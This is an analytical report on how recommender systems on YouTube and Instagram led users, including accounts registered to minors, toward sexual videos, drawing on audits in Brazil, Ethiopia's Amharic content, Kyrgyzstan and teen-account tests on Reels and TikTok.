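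Similar titles could also create links. In *Fighting Zika With Honey*, Kaiser, Rauchfleisch and Córdova (2021) mapped recommendations starting from Brazilian searches for the Zika virus. Some led to an old Yugoslav television series with a similar name. But in 53% of the recommendations, the two videos had no tag in common, so YouTube was using more than uploaders' tags.

The origins of the children's videos also point to a shared audience. *Birds of a Feather Get Recommended Together* (Kaiser and Rauchfleisch, 2020) found that channel recommendations in the United States and Germany grouped channels by theme, language and location. The children's videos, by contrast, came mainly from Latin America and Eastern Europe, according to the New York Times. Home movies from such distant places are unlikely to have similar titles, but the same people could watch them without understanding the language.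 This is still an inference, because the researchers could not see inside the recommender, and similar images may have contributed.

### More than ten steps from most channels

The researchers also counted the steps from every channel in the network to the sexually suggestive group. More than half of the channels had a route to it, but most of those were over ten steps away. The videos of small children lay beyond the suggestive channels.

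Few people would travel that far by accident. If a third of the recommendations at every channel lead one step closer, someone who picks at random will take ten such steps in a row about once in 59,000 attempts (3¹⁰), though a person who keeps clicking for long enough may still get there by chance.

Some starting points were much closer to the cluster. Because the crawl ran for five rounds, every channel it found was at most five steps from one of the 1,851 seeds. Probably only a few channels led towards the cluster, and most routes had to pass through them. The network may also lack some routes, since the crawl did not collect recommendations from channels that first appeared in the fifth round.

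A more serious problem is that this part of the map consists of related-channel lists, which appeared only on desktop computers and which, according to YouTube, few people used. It can therefore include routes that someone clicking on suggested videos would never find. For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) collected more than two million recommendations to test whether YouTube led people towards the far right, and they could reach videos from the most extreme channels only through channel recommendations.

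The evidence is stronger for the last part of the route, from sexual videos to videos of children, because it comes from the recommendations that YouTube attached to the videos themselves. However, the researchers collected 20 recommendations per video, more than many people look at. In the Zika study they collected only ten, because they thought viewers were unlikely to scroll to the bottom of the list.

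A new user in Brazil who started with popular music or politics and only followed recommendations probably had a small chance of reaching the cluster. The risk was much greater for someone already watching sexual videos, whether or not they had any interest in children. This pattern suggests that users rarely entered the cluster but usually stayed once they did, though the researchers published neither rate.

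The New York Times described the second kind of viewer in its account of a server that opened videos and followed YouTube's top suggestions thousands of times. When the server started from sexual videos, the people in the suggested videos often became younger, until YouTube began to recommend a nearly endless stream of videos of partly clothed children. The article states that users don't have to look for videos of children to end up watching them, which is true of the route it describes. But it does not mention that most channels with a route to the cluster were more than ten steps away, so a reader could easily conclude that any harmless video led there within a few clicks.

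YouTube denied that there was a "rabbit hole". Its product director for trust and safety told the newspaper it was not clear that recommendations took people in any one direction. In Berkman Klein Center's *How YouTube was recommending kids' videos to pedophiles*, Kaiser says that the algorithm does not force anyone to click but makes it easier to go down such a path. The map supports his claim because it shows which links existed, though not how many people followed them.

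### Five clicks from a new account

A YouTube user, Matt Watson, had reached similar videos much faster. In a video he published in February 2019, he opened a new account with no connection to his earlier browsing. CTV News reported that, after some searching, he got from the homepage to an innocuous-looking video of children that had attracted suggestive comments in about five clicks. YouTube then filled his recommendations with similar videos.

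Watson's use of search probably explains most of the difference between his five clicks and the ten steps or more in Brazil. A search can start someone near a cluster even if the cluster is far from popular channels. Watson also knew what he was looking for, so his demonstration is poor evidence of how often people reach such clusters by accident.

Watson's session is better evidence of how strongly the first video or two can steer a new account's recommendations. The Brazilian crawl could not capture this effect because it collected recommendations that were not based on anyone's viewing history. Watson recorded only one session, though, and other accounts may have received a different mix.

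### YouTube's response

Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, and the food company Nestlé stopped advertising on YouTube after Watson's video, according to The Guardian's *Fortnite Maker Pulls Ads Over YouTube 'paedophile ring' Claims*. YouTube disabled comments on tens of millions of videos featuring minors. A Google witness explained that the software for detecting bad comments had not worked as well as the company wanted, according to *The Internet Investigation Report* from IICSA, Britain's public inquiry into child sexual abuse. Google also closed 360 accounts, largely for violations related to child sexual abuse material, after reviewing videos that the press had identified. The witness added that Google was working to reduce the risk of inappropriate suggestions beside videos.

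Months after those first reports, YouTube was still promoting the home video from near Rio. When the New York Times told YouTube what the researchers had found, the company removed several videos but left many others up. The recommender also immediately stopped linking some of the videos to each other, which YouTube said was probably due to routine adjustments.

In June 2019, YouTube's *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* announced that the company had extended its existing limits on how often it recommended borderline videos to include videos of minors in "risky situations". It had applied these limits to tens of millions of videos. It also stopped younger minors from streaming live unless an adult was clearly with them.

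YouTube wrote that the vast majority of videos featuring minors, including those in the news reports, broke no rules and that people had posted them innocently. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch disagreed about some of the videos they had seen. Even if YouTube was right about all of those videos, its rules already prohibited "aggregating videos of minors in potentially exploitative ways", and its recommender had automatically put together a similar collection.

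Limiting recommendations makes sense when the individual videos are innocent, because removing them would punish the families who posted them. It is also easier when the videos form a separate group. In the Zika study, Kaiser and colleagues looked for such a group of misleading health videos, which YouTube could have removed easily, but found the misleading videos mixed in with accurate ones. The children's videos formed a recognisable group, so YouTube had a clearer target.

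The researchers wanted YouTube to stop recommending videos of children altogether, and the company could identify such videos automatically. It refused, telling the New York Times that recommendations bring in the most traffic and that creators rely on those clicks. In the Brookings article, Kaiser and Rauchfleisch write that YouTube did turn off recommendations for videos featuring children, but YouTube announced only limits on recommending those it considers risky.

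YouTube also removed the related-channels list, on which the Brazilian map depended. On May 13, 2019, YouTube gave three days' notice of the removal in *Heads up* (2019), saying the list "wasn't frequently used". The notice came three weeks before the New York Times article, but Kaiser and Rauchfleisch say the newspaper was already asking YouTube for comment. Low use is a believable reason for dropping a list that appeared only on desktop, but the timing is also consistent with the newspaper's questions having prompted the decision. YouTube has published nothing that would establish why it made the decision.

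Kaiser and Rauchfleisch had by then decided against an academic paper. Peer review would have taken about a year, and publishing a repeatable method would have shown people how to find the videos. They took legal advice, reported the channels to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and gave their data to the New York Times. They felt able to publish the method once the list was gone and nobody could repeat the crawl. But without the list, nobody can check their distance figures or rerun the crawl to see whether YouTube's changes broke up the cluster.

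## Sexual videos among Amharic searches and recommendations on YouTube

A study of YouTube in Amharic gives figures for the staying rate, which the researchers in Brazil did not publish. Amharic is the working language of Ethiopia's federal government and has more than 25 million native speakers. For *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content*, Nigatu and Raji (2024) interviewed women who use YouTube in Amharic, then ran their own searches and recorded the recommendations. Harmless searches often returned sexual videos that YouTube's rules forbid, and opening one brought up more.

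### Fifteen women's accounts

The fifteen women were aged 18 to 30, and all had a degree or were studying for one. Twelve lived in Ethiopia, two in the United States and one in the United Arab Emirates. Nigatu, a native speaker of Amharic, interviewed each for 45 to 75 minutes.

Most participants found Amharic search poor even when the results contained nothing inappropriate. Three said it worked only if they knew the exact title or the uploader's exact spelling, and one said a missing space could spoil a search. Many people type Amharic in Latin letters instead of the Ge'ez script, with no standard spelling. One woman picked whatever autocomplete offered, even when she would have spelled the words differently. All but one participant had received results in unrelated languages, such as Hindi, Russian or Turkish.

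Sexual videos turned up when the women searched for films, music, artists and literature. One woman saw them when she searched for a religious song before her morning prayers. Two were recommended sexual videos right after harmless ones, such as talk shows. Three had seen sexual or violent videos in Shorts, one while "mindlessly scrolling".

Several women had noticed explicit Amharic words in titles and preview images. Two added that some uploaders blurred the pictures but left the words in full. One woman thought English wording was censored, while in Amharic "there are no guardrails".

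The interviews rely on memory, and Nigatu and Raji recruited participants partly through women's rights groups and their own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common such experiences are. Participants recalled encountering sexual videos through search, the next recommendation and the Shorts feed.

### Sixty-one harmless searches

The researchers based their queries on the most common YouTube searches in Ethiopia and on phrases adapted from earlier audits of search engines. They wrote the queries in both scripts, for a total of 61. For each query, they collected the top 50 results in Ethiopia and in four countries where many Ethiopians live (the United States, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia). They stayed signed out, used a private window and cleared the browser's data before every query so that earlier activity would not affect the results. Between December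 2022 and April 2023, they gathered 9,313 search results. Nigatu then opened the videos and labelled them by title, preview image, sound and picture.

In Latin script, 19 of 31 queries returned sexual videos, each with two to ten in the top 50 results. In Ge'ez script, 17 of 31 did, each with one to twelve. (The total of 61 queries suggests that only 30 were in Ge'ez, which would barely change the share.) The Ge'ez query that returned the most sexual videos was the name of a children's programme. Some of the sexual videos ranked high. One search for a well-known television show returned a sexual video in fourth place, after three genuine episodes.

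If each count refers to a single list of 50, the ranges also limit the overall share of sexual results to between about 2% and 12%. The lower figure assumes that nearly every affected query returned the minimum, and the upper figure assumes that nearly all of them returned close to the maximum.

The queries were a biased sample of what people search for, though. After a first round, the researchers added harmless tags they had found on violating videos, and continued until further tags added little. Tags that uploaders have already attached to sexual videos are more likely than most to return them. The result therefore shows that sexual videos appeared in searches for many popular, innocent topics, but not that six in ten Amharic searches lead to one.

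### Beside a violating video

Nigatu and Raji next opened each sexual video from the searches and recorded all the recommendations that came with it, 3,336 in total. The staying rate is the share of these recommendations that were also sexual. The numbers of recommendations for each country are calculated from the published percentages, and they add up to 3,336. The last column shows how many sexual videos in a row a person would see on average, counting the first, if they chose recommendations at random and the rate stayed the same.

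| Location | Recommendations | Sexual | Staying rate | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 660 | 298 | 45.15% | 1.8 |
| United Kingdom | 549 | 210 | 38.25% | 1.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 594 | 211 | 35.52% | 1.6 |
| United States | 525 | 98 | 18.67% | 1.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,008 | 159 | 15.78% | 1.2 |

Even in Ethiopia, someone who clicked suggestions at random would usually leave the sexual videos after one or two. But people don't click at random, and a list of ten suggestions beside a sexual video there would include four or five more on average. A curious viewer could easily continue, and a viewer who wanted to leave would still see the titles and preview images. These rates are for a visitor with no history and could be higher on an ordinary account.

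The averages don't show the large differences between videos. One video came from a channel that posted only sexual videos in Amharic and had YouTube's verification badge. Every recommendation beside it was another sexual video from the same channel, so the staying rate at that point was 100%. Nigatu and Raji also describe a verified channel of this kind with more than 23 million views. Viewers may well take the badge as approval of what a channel posts, although it only confirms who runs the channel.

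Because the sexual videos tended to appear together in the same lists, the differences between countries are less certain than the number of recommendations would imply. If each video came with 20 recommendations, the Ethiopian figure rests on only 33 lists, and one list made up entirely of sexual videos would account for three of the 45 percentage points. The videos the researchers opened came from their searches and may also have differed between countries. The table is therefore not good evidence that YouTube protects viewers in Saudi Arabia better than viewers in Britain.

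The label was also broad, covering recordings of sexual acts and sexual violence, sex scenes cut from films, animals mating, and educational videos with explicit preview images. YouTube forbids film clips that isolate the sexual content, but footage of animals mating in a zoo probably breaks no rule, so the share of violating videos was somewhat lower than the table shows. Only one person labelled the videos, so there is no measure of how often a second Amharic speaker would have disagreed.

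The study has no matching figure for how often harmless videos lead to sexual ones, because the researchers did not open harmless videos and record what appeared beside them. The evidence on this comes from the searches and from the two women who came across sexual videos after watching talk shows and similar videos. The other recommendations offer a further hint. About a third of those beside sexual videos were for entertainment, such as talk shows and games, and between 3.6% (in Ethiopia) and 11.8% (in the United States) were for religious songs and sermons. YouTube had evidently linked sexual videos to sermons. If the link came from a shared audience, YouTube might also recommend sexual videos beside sermons, but someone would have to start from the sermons to find out.

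### Why the videos stayed up and spread

Three factors seem to work together: weak language tools and a shortage of reviewers leave violating videos online, misleading labels attach them to popular topics, and the recommender then links them to one another.

Uploaders write the labels, and Nigatu and Raji found that some used the names of famous people and programmes, while some claimed professional credentials. Others disguised explicit wording, or put the explicit part where software or a reviewer who reads only English was unlikely to notice it. Channels also promoted one another. The false credentials convinced some viewers. In the 371 legible comments from one channel's three most popular videos, people thanked the uploader for professional advice, and one described a real medical condition and asked for help. About 5% of the comments objected to the videos, and one commenter gave their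 age as 16.

Amharic makes such labels hard for software to check. *An Amharic sexually explicit content detection model* (Endalie, 2026) gives the example of the word for "power", which people can write in seven ways that all sound the same. A filter that lists only one spelling will miss the other six unless it first converts them to a common form. Search engines have the same problem, and when one misses the proper matches for a query, a video labelled with many popular names has less competition.

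*Optimized Text Embedding Models and Benchmarks for Amharic Passage Retrieval* (2025) cites Nigatu and Raji as finding that search systems misread what users want. That is a plausible reading of their results, but Nigatu and Raji did not test YouTube's search engine separately from uploaders' tactics, and either could produce the same search results.

Using a report that Google filed under European law, Nigatu and Raji calculated that 89.2% of YouTube's human moderators worked in English in late summer 2023. Only 363 people, or 2.1%, worked in a language other than English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German or Italian. But the figures cover the official languages of the European Union, so they don't show how many people at YouTube can read Amharic.

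A large English-speaking staff may also reflect a large volume of English videos. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* finds that, relative to the amount of content in each language, YouTube has more moderators for most European Union languages than for English, as The Media Leader also reported. By the same measure, languages of the Global South get on average 55% of English's allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on X, formerly Twitter. This evidence suggests that YouTube under-staffs these languages, but much less than X does.

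The channels provide evidence for the third part of the mechanism. The searches led to 30 channels with sexual videos and the recommendations to 110, with only nine in both groups. Of the channels from the searches, 25 posted only Ethiopian videos in Amharic, compared with 53 of the 110 from the recommendations. The recommender had therefore connected Amharic sexual videos with sexual videos in other languages. Some of the channels were very large, including one with 36 million subscribers, more than the roughly 25 million native Amharic speakers in Nigatu and Raji's estimate. Such connections could come from a shared audience or similar images, but not from Amharic labels.

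Sexual videos in Amharic searches and recommendations would barely affect YouTube's own measure of violating content, the violative view rate. YouTube estimated this rate at nine to ten views in every 10,000 for the second quarter of 2023, but Nigatu and Raji point out that it was unclear which languages the estimate covered. Suppose, for illustration, that Amharic videos received one in every thousand views on YouTube and that a tenth of those views went to violating videos. That would add one view in 10,000 to the worldwide rate, no more than the width of the published range.

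### How the women protected themselves

Seven of the fifteen women had reported sexually explicit videos to YouTube. Two women had received a notice that YouTube had removed something they reported, counting harmful videos of any kind. Others heard nothing, and YouTube told one that the video was not harmful. Two said they had lost hope after reporting videos repeatedly. One participant had less faith in reporting because she had worked as a moderator for a large social media company. She suspected that videos in her language were a low priority.

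Some also doubted that the rules were written with them in mind. One woman said, "I do not think what I feel matters," after explaining that her country and others define right and wrong differently.

So they relied on other methods. Four used YouTube's option to stop recommending a video or channel. Three skipped past videos, one of them as fast as she could because she believed that even pausing on a video would bring more like it. Her caution makes sense, since recommenders give a lot of weight to the first seconds of viewing. Another woman kept separate Google accounts for religion, study and entertainment, each with its own subscriptions, so that nothing disturbing would appear during a sermon or a lecture. The only unwanted results she still got were religious videos from another faith, which she didn't mind.

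When people stop reporting videos, moderators lose one of the few signals that work in any language. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, retells the account of an Amharic speaker who moderated TikTok videos in Kenya. His queue included videos in many African languages he didn't know. He usually left a video up if the pictures looked harmless and nobody had reported it, but took it down if many people had. A video with harmless pictures and an explicit soundtrack would therefore usually stay up until enough viewers reported it. Chamisa runs a company that sells moderation tools for African languages and so has an interest in the problem, but the moderator's story first appeared in the Christian Science Monitor.

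### Moderation in other under-served languages

Nigatu and Raji state that they did not estimate how common violating videos are or compare Amharic with any other language. The study therefore doesn't show whether Amharic speakers see more sexual videos than English speakers do, though Mozilla had earlier found that people in non-English-speaking countries came across more videos they regretted watching. The interviewees were educated women, and Amharic is one of more than 80 languages spoken in Ethiopia. Later research supports part of the explanation, but it tests moderation tools on text, not YouTube's recommendations.

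Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 specialists who build language tools or detect harmful posts in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. They note that companies rely on captions, transcripts and subtitles even when they moderate video, so companies that process a language poorly also moderate its videos poorly. The specialists described failures at every stage. Language-identification software often fails on posts that mix a local language with English, and companies then send posts to moderators who can't read them. Standard programs also split words in the wrong places. In one Tamil example, a program reduced a sexual word to the word for "sprout", and the filter missed it.

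The interviewees did not think more data would solve all of this. They also blamed low investment in countries that bring in little revenue, and companies' refusal to share posts with local researchers. Most came from outside the large platforms, but several who had worked at Meta or TikTok made similar complaints.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current AI systems distinguish safe from unsafe chatbot requests in ten African languages, including Amharic. An AI model generated the requests in English, Google Translate translated them, and paid native speakers labelled them and checked the translations. Nearly half of the specialised safety filters scored 53.1% or less. About half the requests were unsafe, so random guessing would have scored around 50%. Some filters missed harmful requests, and others flagged harmless ones. The large commercial models did much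 better, and one open model adapted to African languages reached 90.6%. A small filter trained for the study competed with models up to 30 times its size, so a company could probably build a usable filter for these languages cheaply.

More capable moderation models help some languages more than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) compared five open moderation systems with native speakers in eleven languages, and the systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of 55 cases. The stronger systems improved in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew. The Hindi result may matter for Amharic, which people also often type in Latin letters. The tests covered hateful text, not sexual videos, and two of the three authors work for a company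 that sells safety tools.

Endalie built a filter to detect sexually explicit Amharic text. It was trained on 34,710 Amharic comments and posts from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and X, about half of them sexually explicit, and was 94% accurate. Endalie writes that no platform uses such a model, although outsiders cannot verify this.

The filter scored 94% on an evenly split collection, but its warnings would be less reliable on a real platform if explicit comments were rarer there. The results suggest that it wrongly flags about 5% of harmless comments. If 100 in every 10,000 comments were explicit, the filter would catch 94 of them but also flag about 495 harmless ones, so five in six of its warnings would be false. It could still help choose which comments a person should check, as long as the platform employs enough people who read Amharic. The filter works only on text, so it would have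 to be combined with speech recognition and software that reads writing in images to deal with the videos that Nigatu and Raji found.

Having too few moderators can limit what even a good filter achieves. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that if the moderators Twitter reported in 2023 had reviewed posts promptly, they would have prevented about a quarter of exposure to hateful posts on average across six languages. For Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, the reduction would have been close to zero.

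### What YouTube shows new users in Kyrgyzstan

An audit in Kyrgyzstan tested how well YouTube's recommender works out what a new user wants when that user speaks another under-served language. It counted the languages of the videos but not how many were sexual or otherwise violated policy, so it offers no evidence about exposure to such videos.

Parents in Bishkek, the capital, had told researchers that YouTube was teaching their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. To check this, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026), in *Empire Amplifier*, simulated 232 new users in Bishkek and another 232 in Kochkor, a village in a region where almost nobody speaks Russian as a first language. Each browser, with Kyrgyz as its preferred language, opened YouTube's homepage and recorded the first six videos.

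Kyrgyz and Russian videos were about equally common in Bishkek. In Kochkor, Russian videos were if anything slightly more common, but the difference between the two places was not significant. A new user in the village got roughly the same mix of languages as one in the capital, which fits a recommender that relies on what is popular across the country when it has no other information.

Ambiguous queries returned more results in the larger language. The researchers searched for 52 terms that are spelled the same in Kyrgyz and Russian, many of them names from international pop culture. The odds that a result was in Russian were nearly five times the odds that it was in Kyrgyz. Nigatu and Raji had run into a worse version of this problem while labelling their videos. When they searched for a title containing an Amharic word that sounds like a common English one, YouTube returned playlists with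 pornographic preview images.

Escher and colleagues also gave simulated users a viewing history of ten videos and then let them browse for eight steps. Those who had watched Russian children's videos kept getting mostly Russian recommendations, and those who had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz ones. Only the users who had watched Kyrgyz children's videos were led to other content. By the last step, YouTube was recommending them more videos in English, and more with no words, than videos in Kyrgyz.

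Shared audiences might explain this, since children who watch Kyrgyz cartoons probably also watch wordless and foreign ones, which have far more viewers to create links. The researchers mention popularity as a possible cause but did not test it. A shortage of videos doesn't explain it, because two Kyrgyz children's channels alone had more than 1,300 hours between them.

Families could change a child's recommendations by sharing a device. After an adult had watched Kyrgyz videos on it, the simulated child got mainly Kyrgyz recommendations throughout. The woman with three Google accounts, by contrast, had split her viewing history so that one part could not affect another. The better method for a family depends on what the adults watch, because a child who borrows a parent's phone gets recommendations based on everything watched on it.

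## Instagram Reels and accounts registered to 13-year-olds

Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all say they recommend different videos to minors and adults, so a teenager with their own account should get safer recommendations than a child who borrows a parent's phone. In early 2024, Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, compared a teenager's feed with an adult's on TikTok and on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed. The feeds differed greatly on TikTok but hardly at all on Reels.

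### Forty minutes on two feeds

Edelson, in *Teen Experiences on Social Media*, describes opening new accounts on both platforms for two invented people, a 13-year-old girl and a 23-year-old woman. She added no friends, followed nobody and never searched during the test. She scrolled through the feeds by hand, watching sexually suggestive videos to the end and swiping quickly past the rest. She admits she wasn't perfectly consistent and lingered over some concert clips.

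She recorded her screen and later scored each video from 0 to 2. A video with nothing suggestive scored 0. Suggestive poses or tight, revealing clothing scored 1. Lingerie, other clothes that people don't wear in public, and explicit sexual talk or images scored 2.

Edelson then averaged the scores over each 30-second window, weighting each video by how long she had watched it. If she watched a video scored 2 for 20 seconds and one scored 1 for 10 seconds, the window's average was (20 × 2 + 10 × 1)/30, or about 1.67. She weighted by time because people experience a feed second by second. The averages over the first 40 minutes were:

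| | 13-year-old | 23-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram Reels | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| TikTok | 0.05 | 0.54 |

On TikTok, the girl's score was less than a tenth of the woman's. On Reels, the girl's score was nine-tenths of the woman's, and two and a half times the woman's score on TikTok.

The average scores also limit how long the girl can have spent watching the most explicit videos, which scored 2. Since her viewing on Reels averaged 1.35, these videos must have filled at least 14 of her 40 minutes there (35%, if everything else scored 1) and at most 27 minutes (67.5%, if everything else scored 0). On TikTok, she can have spent no more than one minute on them.

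These are shares of time. The share of videos was probably lower, because Edelson kept watching the suggestive ones and skipped the others. If she watched each explicit video for 30 seconds and swiped past each harmless one after three, a feed with only 17% explicit videos would score 1.35. The real feed also contained many milder videos, and Edelson describes a "steady content diet" of suggestive material, so this example probably understates how common such videos were. The comparison between accounts is more reliable than any single score, because she tried to watch the same way on all four.

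On Reels, videos scored 2 began to appear by the third minute for both the girl and the woman, and appeared regularly before the tenth. Both platforms settled at their usual level between the fifth and tenth minutes. This quick change is consistent with a recommender that has almost no other data to learn from.

Nearly all the sexual videos on Reels in effect advertised the uploader's paid accounts elsewhere. The uploaders therefore had a financial reason to reach as many viewers as possible, and a recommender that promotes videos people watch to the end suited them.

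Edelson also saw videos on Reels that sexualised young girls, though she did not consider them illegal. She swiped away as fast as she could, but they kept appearing. The recommender may have been linking them to the suggestive videos of adults that she did watch, as YouTube's recommender had done in Brazil.

The published scores come from one pair of invented users, and Edelson did both the scrolling and the scoring. She writes that her other tests gave similar results and that she needed many more accounts to know how consistent they were. The 0.15 gap between the two Reels accounts could easily be chance, but the difference between Reels and TikTok is much harder to attribute to chance.

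### The Wall Street Journal's tests

The Wall Street Journal ran its own tests with a similar method, mostly between January and April 2024. Its article *Instagram Recommends Sexual Videos to Accounts for 13-Year-Olds, Tests Show* (2024) covers more than a dozen tests, including Edelson's. Again, the accounts didn't follow anyone or search for anything, and they also didn't like, save or click on any videos.

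The first clips included comedy, cars, stunts and people getting hurt, along with women dancing or posing suggestively. The accounts watched the clips of women and skipped the rest. Adult performers began to appear in as little as three minutes, and within 20 minutes their promotions dominated the feeds. In June, the Journal opened another account registered to a 13-year-old and watched only recommended videos that featured women. Within half an hour, Instagram was recommending one explicitly sexual video after another.

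Some of these videos broke Instagram's rules, including one in which a performer briefly exposed herself. Others were only suggestive. Meta's guidelines allowed suggestive videos on the platform but said that Instagram should not recommend them to users of any age, except from accounts they followed. The recommendations to Edelson's 23-year-old test user therefore also fell short of the guidelines. Most of the testing took place after January 2024, when Meta announced tighter limits on sensitive content for teenagers.

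TikTok and Snapchat did not give teenage accounts the same kind of feed as Instagram. The Journal and Edelson found that TikTok showed almost no sexual material to an account registered to a minor, even after they used it to search for adult performers, follow them and like their videos. A TikTok engineer attributed this to stricter standards for minors and a greater willingness to risk blocking harmless videos.

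That willingness matters because the ranker can undo much of what an imperfect filter achieves. Suppose a catalogue of billions of videos contains ten million sexual ones, and a filter removes 99% of them. The 100,000 that remain are a tiny part of the catalogue, but more than any teenager could watch. If the ranker detects that an account lingers on such videos, it can fill the feed with them. A platform can reduce the supply further by blocking anything doubtful, which also removes some harmless videos but still leaves teenagers plenty to watch.

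According to the Journal, an internal Meta analysis from 2022 suggested that the most effective way to protect teenagers would be a separate recommendation system for them, which Meta did not build. The same analysis found that teenagers saw three times as many prohibited posts containing nudity as users over 30 did, and 1.7 times as much prohibited violence, and that Meta's automated efforts to keep such posts from teenagers were often too weak to work.

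Those ratios cover actual users, not test accounts, but without the underlying rates they don't show how often a teenager saw a prohibited post. They also compare teenagers with people over 30, so they may partly reflect a general difference between younger and older users. A 23-year-old might have seen nearly as many prohibited posts as a 13-year-old, which is roughly what Edelson found.

In late 2023, safety staff at Meta discussed whether it would be enough to bring minors' exposure to prohibited material down to the adult level. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said it would not be, given what the company had told the public about teenagers' safety. Edelson's test suggests that a few months later, minors were still seeing about as much prohibited material as adults, at least on accounts that watched suggestive videos.

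### Were the tests artificial?

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the Journal's work "an artificial experiment" that did not match how teenagers use Instagram. He added that the company had meaningfully reduced the amount of sensitive content teenagers might see in the preceding months.

Stone had a point about typical use. Few teenagers watch every suggestive video to the end while swiping past nearly everything else, and most follow friends, whose posts give the recommender evidence of other interests. The tests therefore can't show what an average 13-year-old sees or how many teenagers have feeds like these.

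A 13-year-old could plausibly behave as the test accounts did. Almost the only sign of interest these accounts gave was watching videos to the end. The results show that this was enough for Instagram to recommend more explicit videos, and that its age filter let such videos through. A teenager who was curious for a quarter of an hour, or who kept watching out of surprise, could give the same signal.

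Artificial behaviour also cannot explain why the platforms differed. Edelson used the same viewing behaviour on TikTok and Reels accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and got a score of 0.05 on TikTok and 1.35 on Reels. The Journal also reports, citing former employees, that Meta's safety staff ran similar tests in 2021 and got comparable results, so they evidently considered the method worth using.

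The tests don't show how much of the result came from the accounts lingering on suggestive videos. Instagram recommended such videos before the accounts had shown any interest in them, but every account then watched them to the end. Testing accounts that watched all videos for the same length of time would have shown whether the feed became more explicit anyway.

### Following young gymnasts

In 2023, the Journal had tested how Reels responds to a stronger signal, the accounts a user follows, in an article Fox Business reprinted as *Instagram's algorithm delivers toxic video mix to adults who follow children*. Reporters had noticed that young gymnasts, cheerleaders and influencers often had many adult men among their thousands of followers, and that many followers had also shown an interest in sexual material. They opened new accounts registered to adults, followed only these young people,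 and recorded what Reels recommended.

Instagram showed these accounts a mix of sexual videos of adults and suggestive footage of children, with ads for major brands in between. The recommendations got worse when the accounts also followed some of the young people's followers. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, separately ran similar tests and got similar results.

A shared audience could explain this, as it could for the home movies in Brazil. If a woman opens an account to follow her niece's gymnastics team, the recommender may group her with the men who follow the same children. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Journal that niche content "provides a much stronger signal than general interest content".

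Meta said the tests had produced a manufactured experience that did not represent what billions of users see. This objection is stronger here than it was for the 2024 tests, because the reporters chose to follow accounts whose followers already worried them, and few people follow only child athletes. The test accounts also belonged to adults, so the results can't establish whether Instagram protects minors. Still, following children's ordinary accounts was enough for Instagram to show the test accounts sexual videos, without any search for them.

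Vaishnavi J, Meta's former head of youth policy, told the Journal that safety reviewers had warned shortly before Reels launched in 2020 that it could chain videos of children together with inappropriate ones. They advised Meta either to improve its detection of such content or not to recommend videos of minors at all. J said the company did neither at the time. A Meta vice president replied that the company had tested Reels for nearly a year, with robust safety controls, before releasing it widely.

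Current and former employees told the Journal that fixing the problem would require significant changes to algorithms that also keep ordinary users engaged. According to company documents the newspaper reviewed, Meta broadly barred safety staff from making changes that might measurably reduce the number of daily users. If Meta applied the rule as described, it could reject a change that made Reels safer for children because some adults would then open Instagram less often.

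In August 2023, the Journal told Meta what it had found. In mid-November, the Canadian centre said Instagram was still steadily recommending sexualised videos of adults and children. Meta said it had expanded its systems for detecting suspicious users and was removing tens of thousands of their accounts a month. Removing these accounts could eventually weaken the link between child athletes and sexual videos in Instagram's recommendations, because these users are part of the audience that creates it.

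### Teen Accounts

In September 2024, Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which give minors stricter settings by default. The accounts are private, limit who can message the user, and use the strictest level of Instagram's sensitive content control, which is supposed to reduce suggestive and violent recommendations. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings.

Five months later, a failure at Instagram showed how much depends on such filters. In late February 2025, users reported that their Reels feeds had suddenly filled with graphic violence, including footage of people being killed. Some had chosen the strictest sensitive content setting. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the error responsible, but did not explain what had gone wrong. These users had not prepared their accounts for a test, and many had shown no interest in such videos. The violent videos must already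 have been on Instagram or reaching it, so the system that failed that day normally kept them out of most people's feeds. The incident does not show how often sexual videos get past the filter on an ordinary day.

Three groups of researchers have since tested the new protections. *Scary Feeds*, by the American advocacy group Accountable Tech, covers five new Teen Accounts with stated ages from 14 to 17. Volunteers aged 18 to 22 ran each account for two weeks in spring 2025. Accountable Tech chose whom the accounts followed. Four followed popular health, fitness or dieting accounts and some hobby accounts, while the fifth, the control, followed only ten of Instagram's most popular accounts. The volunteers could like, save and comment on recommended videos for up to an hour a day, but could not search or follow anyone new. They flagged anything they considered harmful, disturbing or obscene.

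The volunteers flagged 61 items, and all five accounts received at least one sexual recommendation. But 28 of the 35 sexual items came from the control account. If the other four volunteers used their full hour every day, they flagged seven sexual items in 56 hours, or one every eight hours. The control account's rate was two an hour.

Accountable Tech concludes from the control account that such videos may often be part of the baseline experience. But the volunteer's diary suggests another explanation, because he had liked a couple of suggestive videos and pressed "Interested" on another. He estimated that afterwards about 80% of his feed was crude sex jokes or videos about relationships. The account was a control for interest in fitness but not in sex. Its feed is better evidence that Instagram responded strongly to a few signals of sexual interest from a minor's account, even with the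 strictest setting on.

The counts are also rough because the volunteers had no common definition of what to flag. They sometimes encountered long runs of sexual videos, so the counts may understate how many they saw. Most of the sexual examples were jokes and memes, whereas promotions by adult performers filled the feeds in 2024. This might be a sign of progress, but the two tests can't establish that because they involved different people and accounts and had no common scale.

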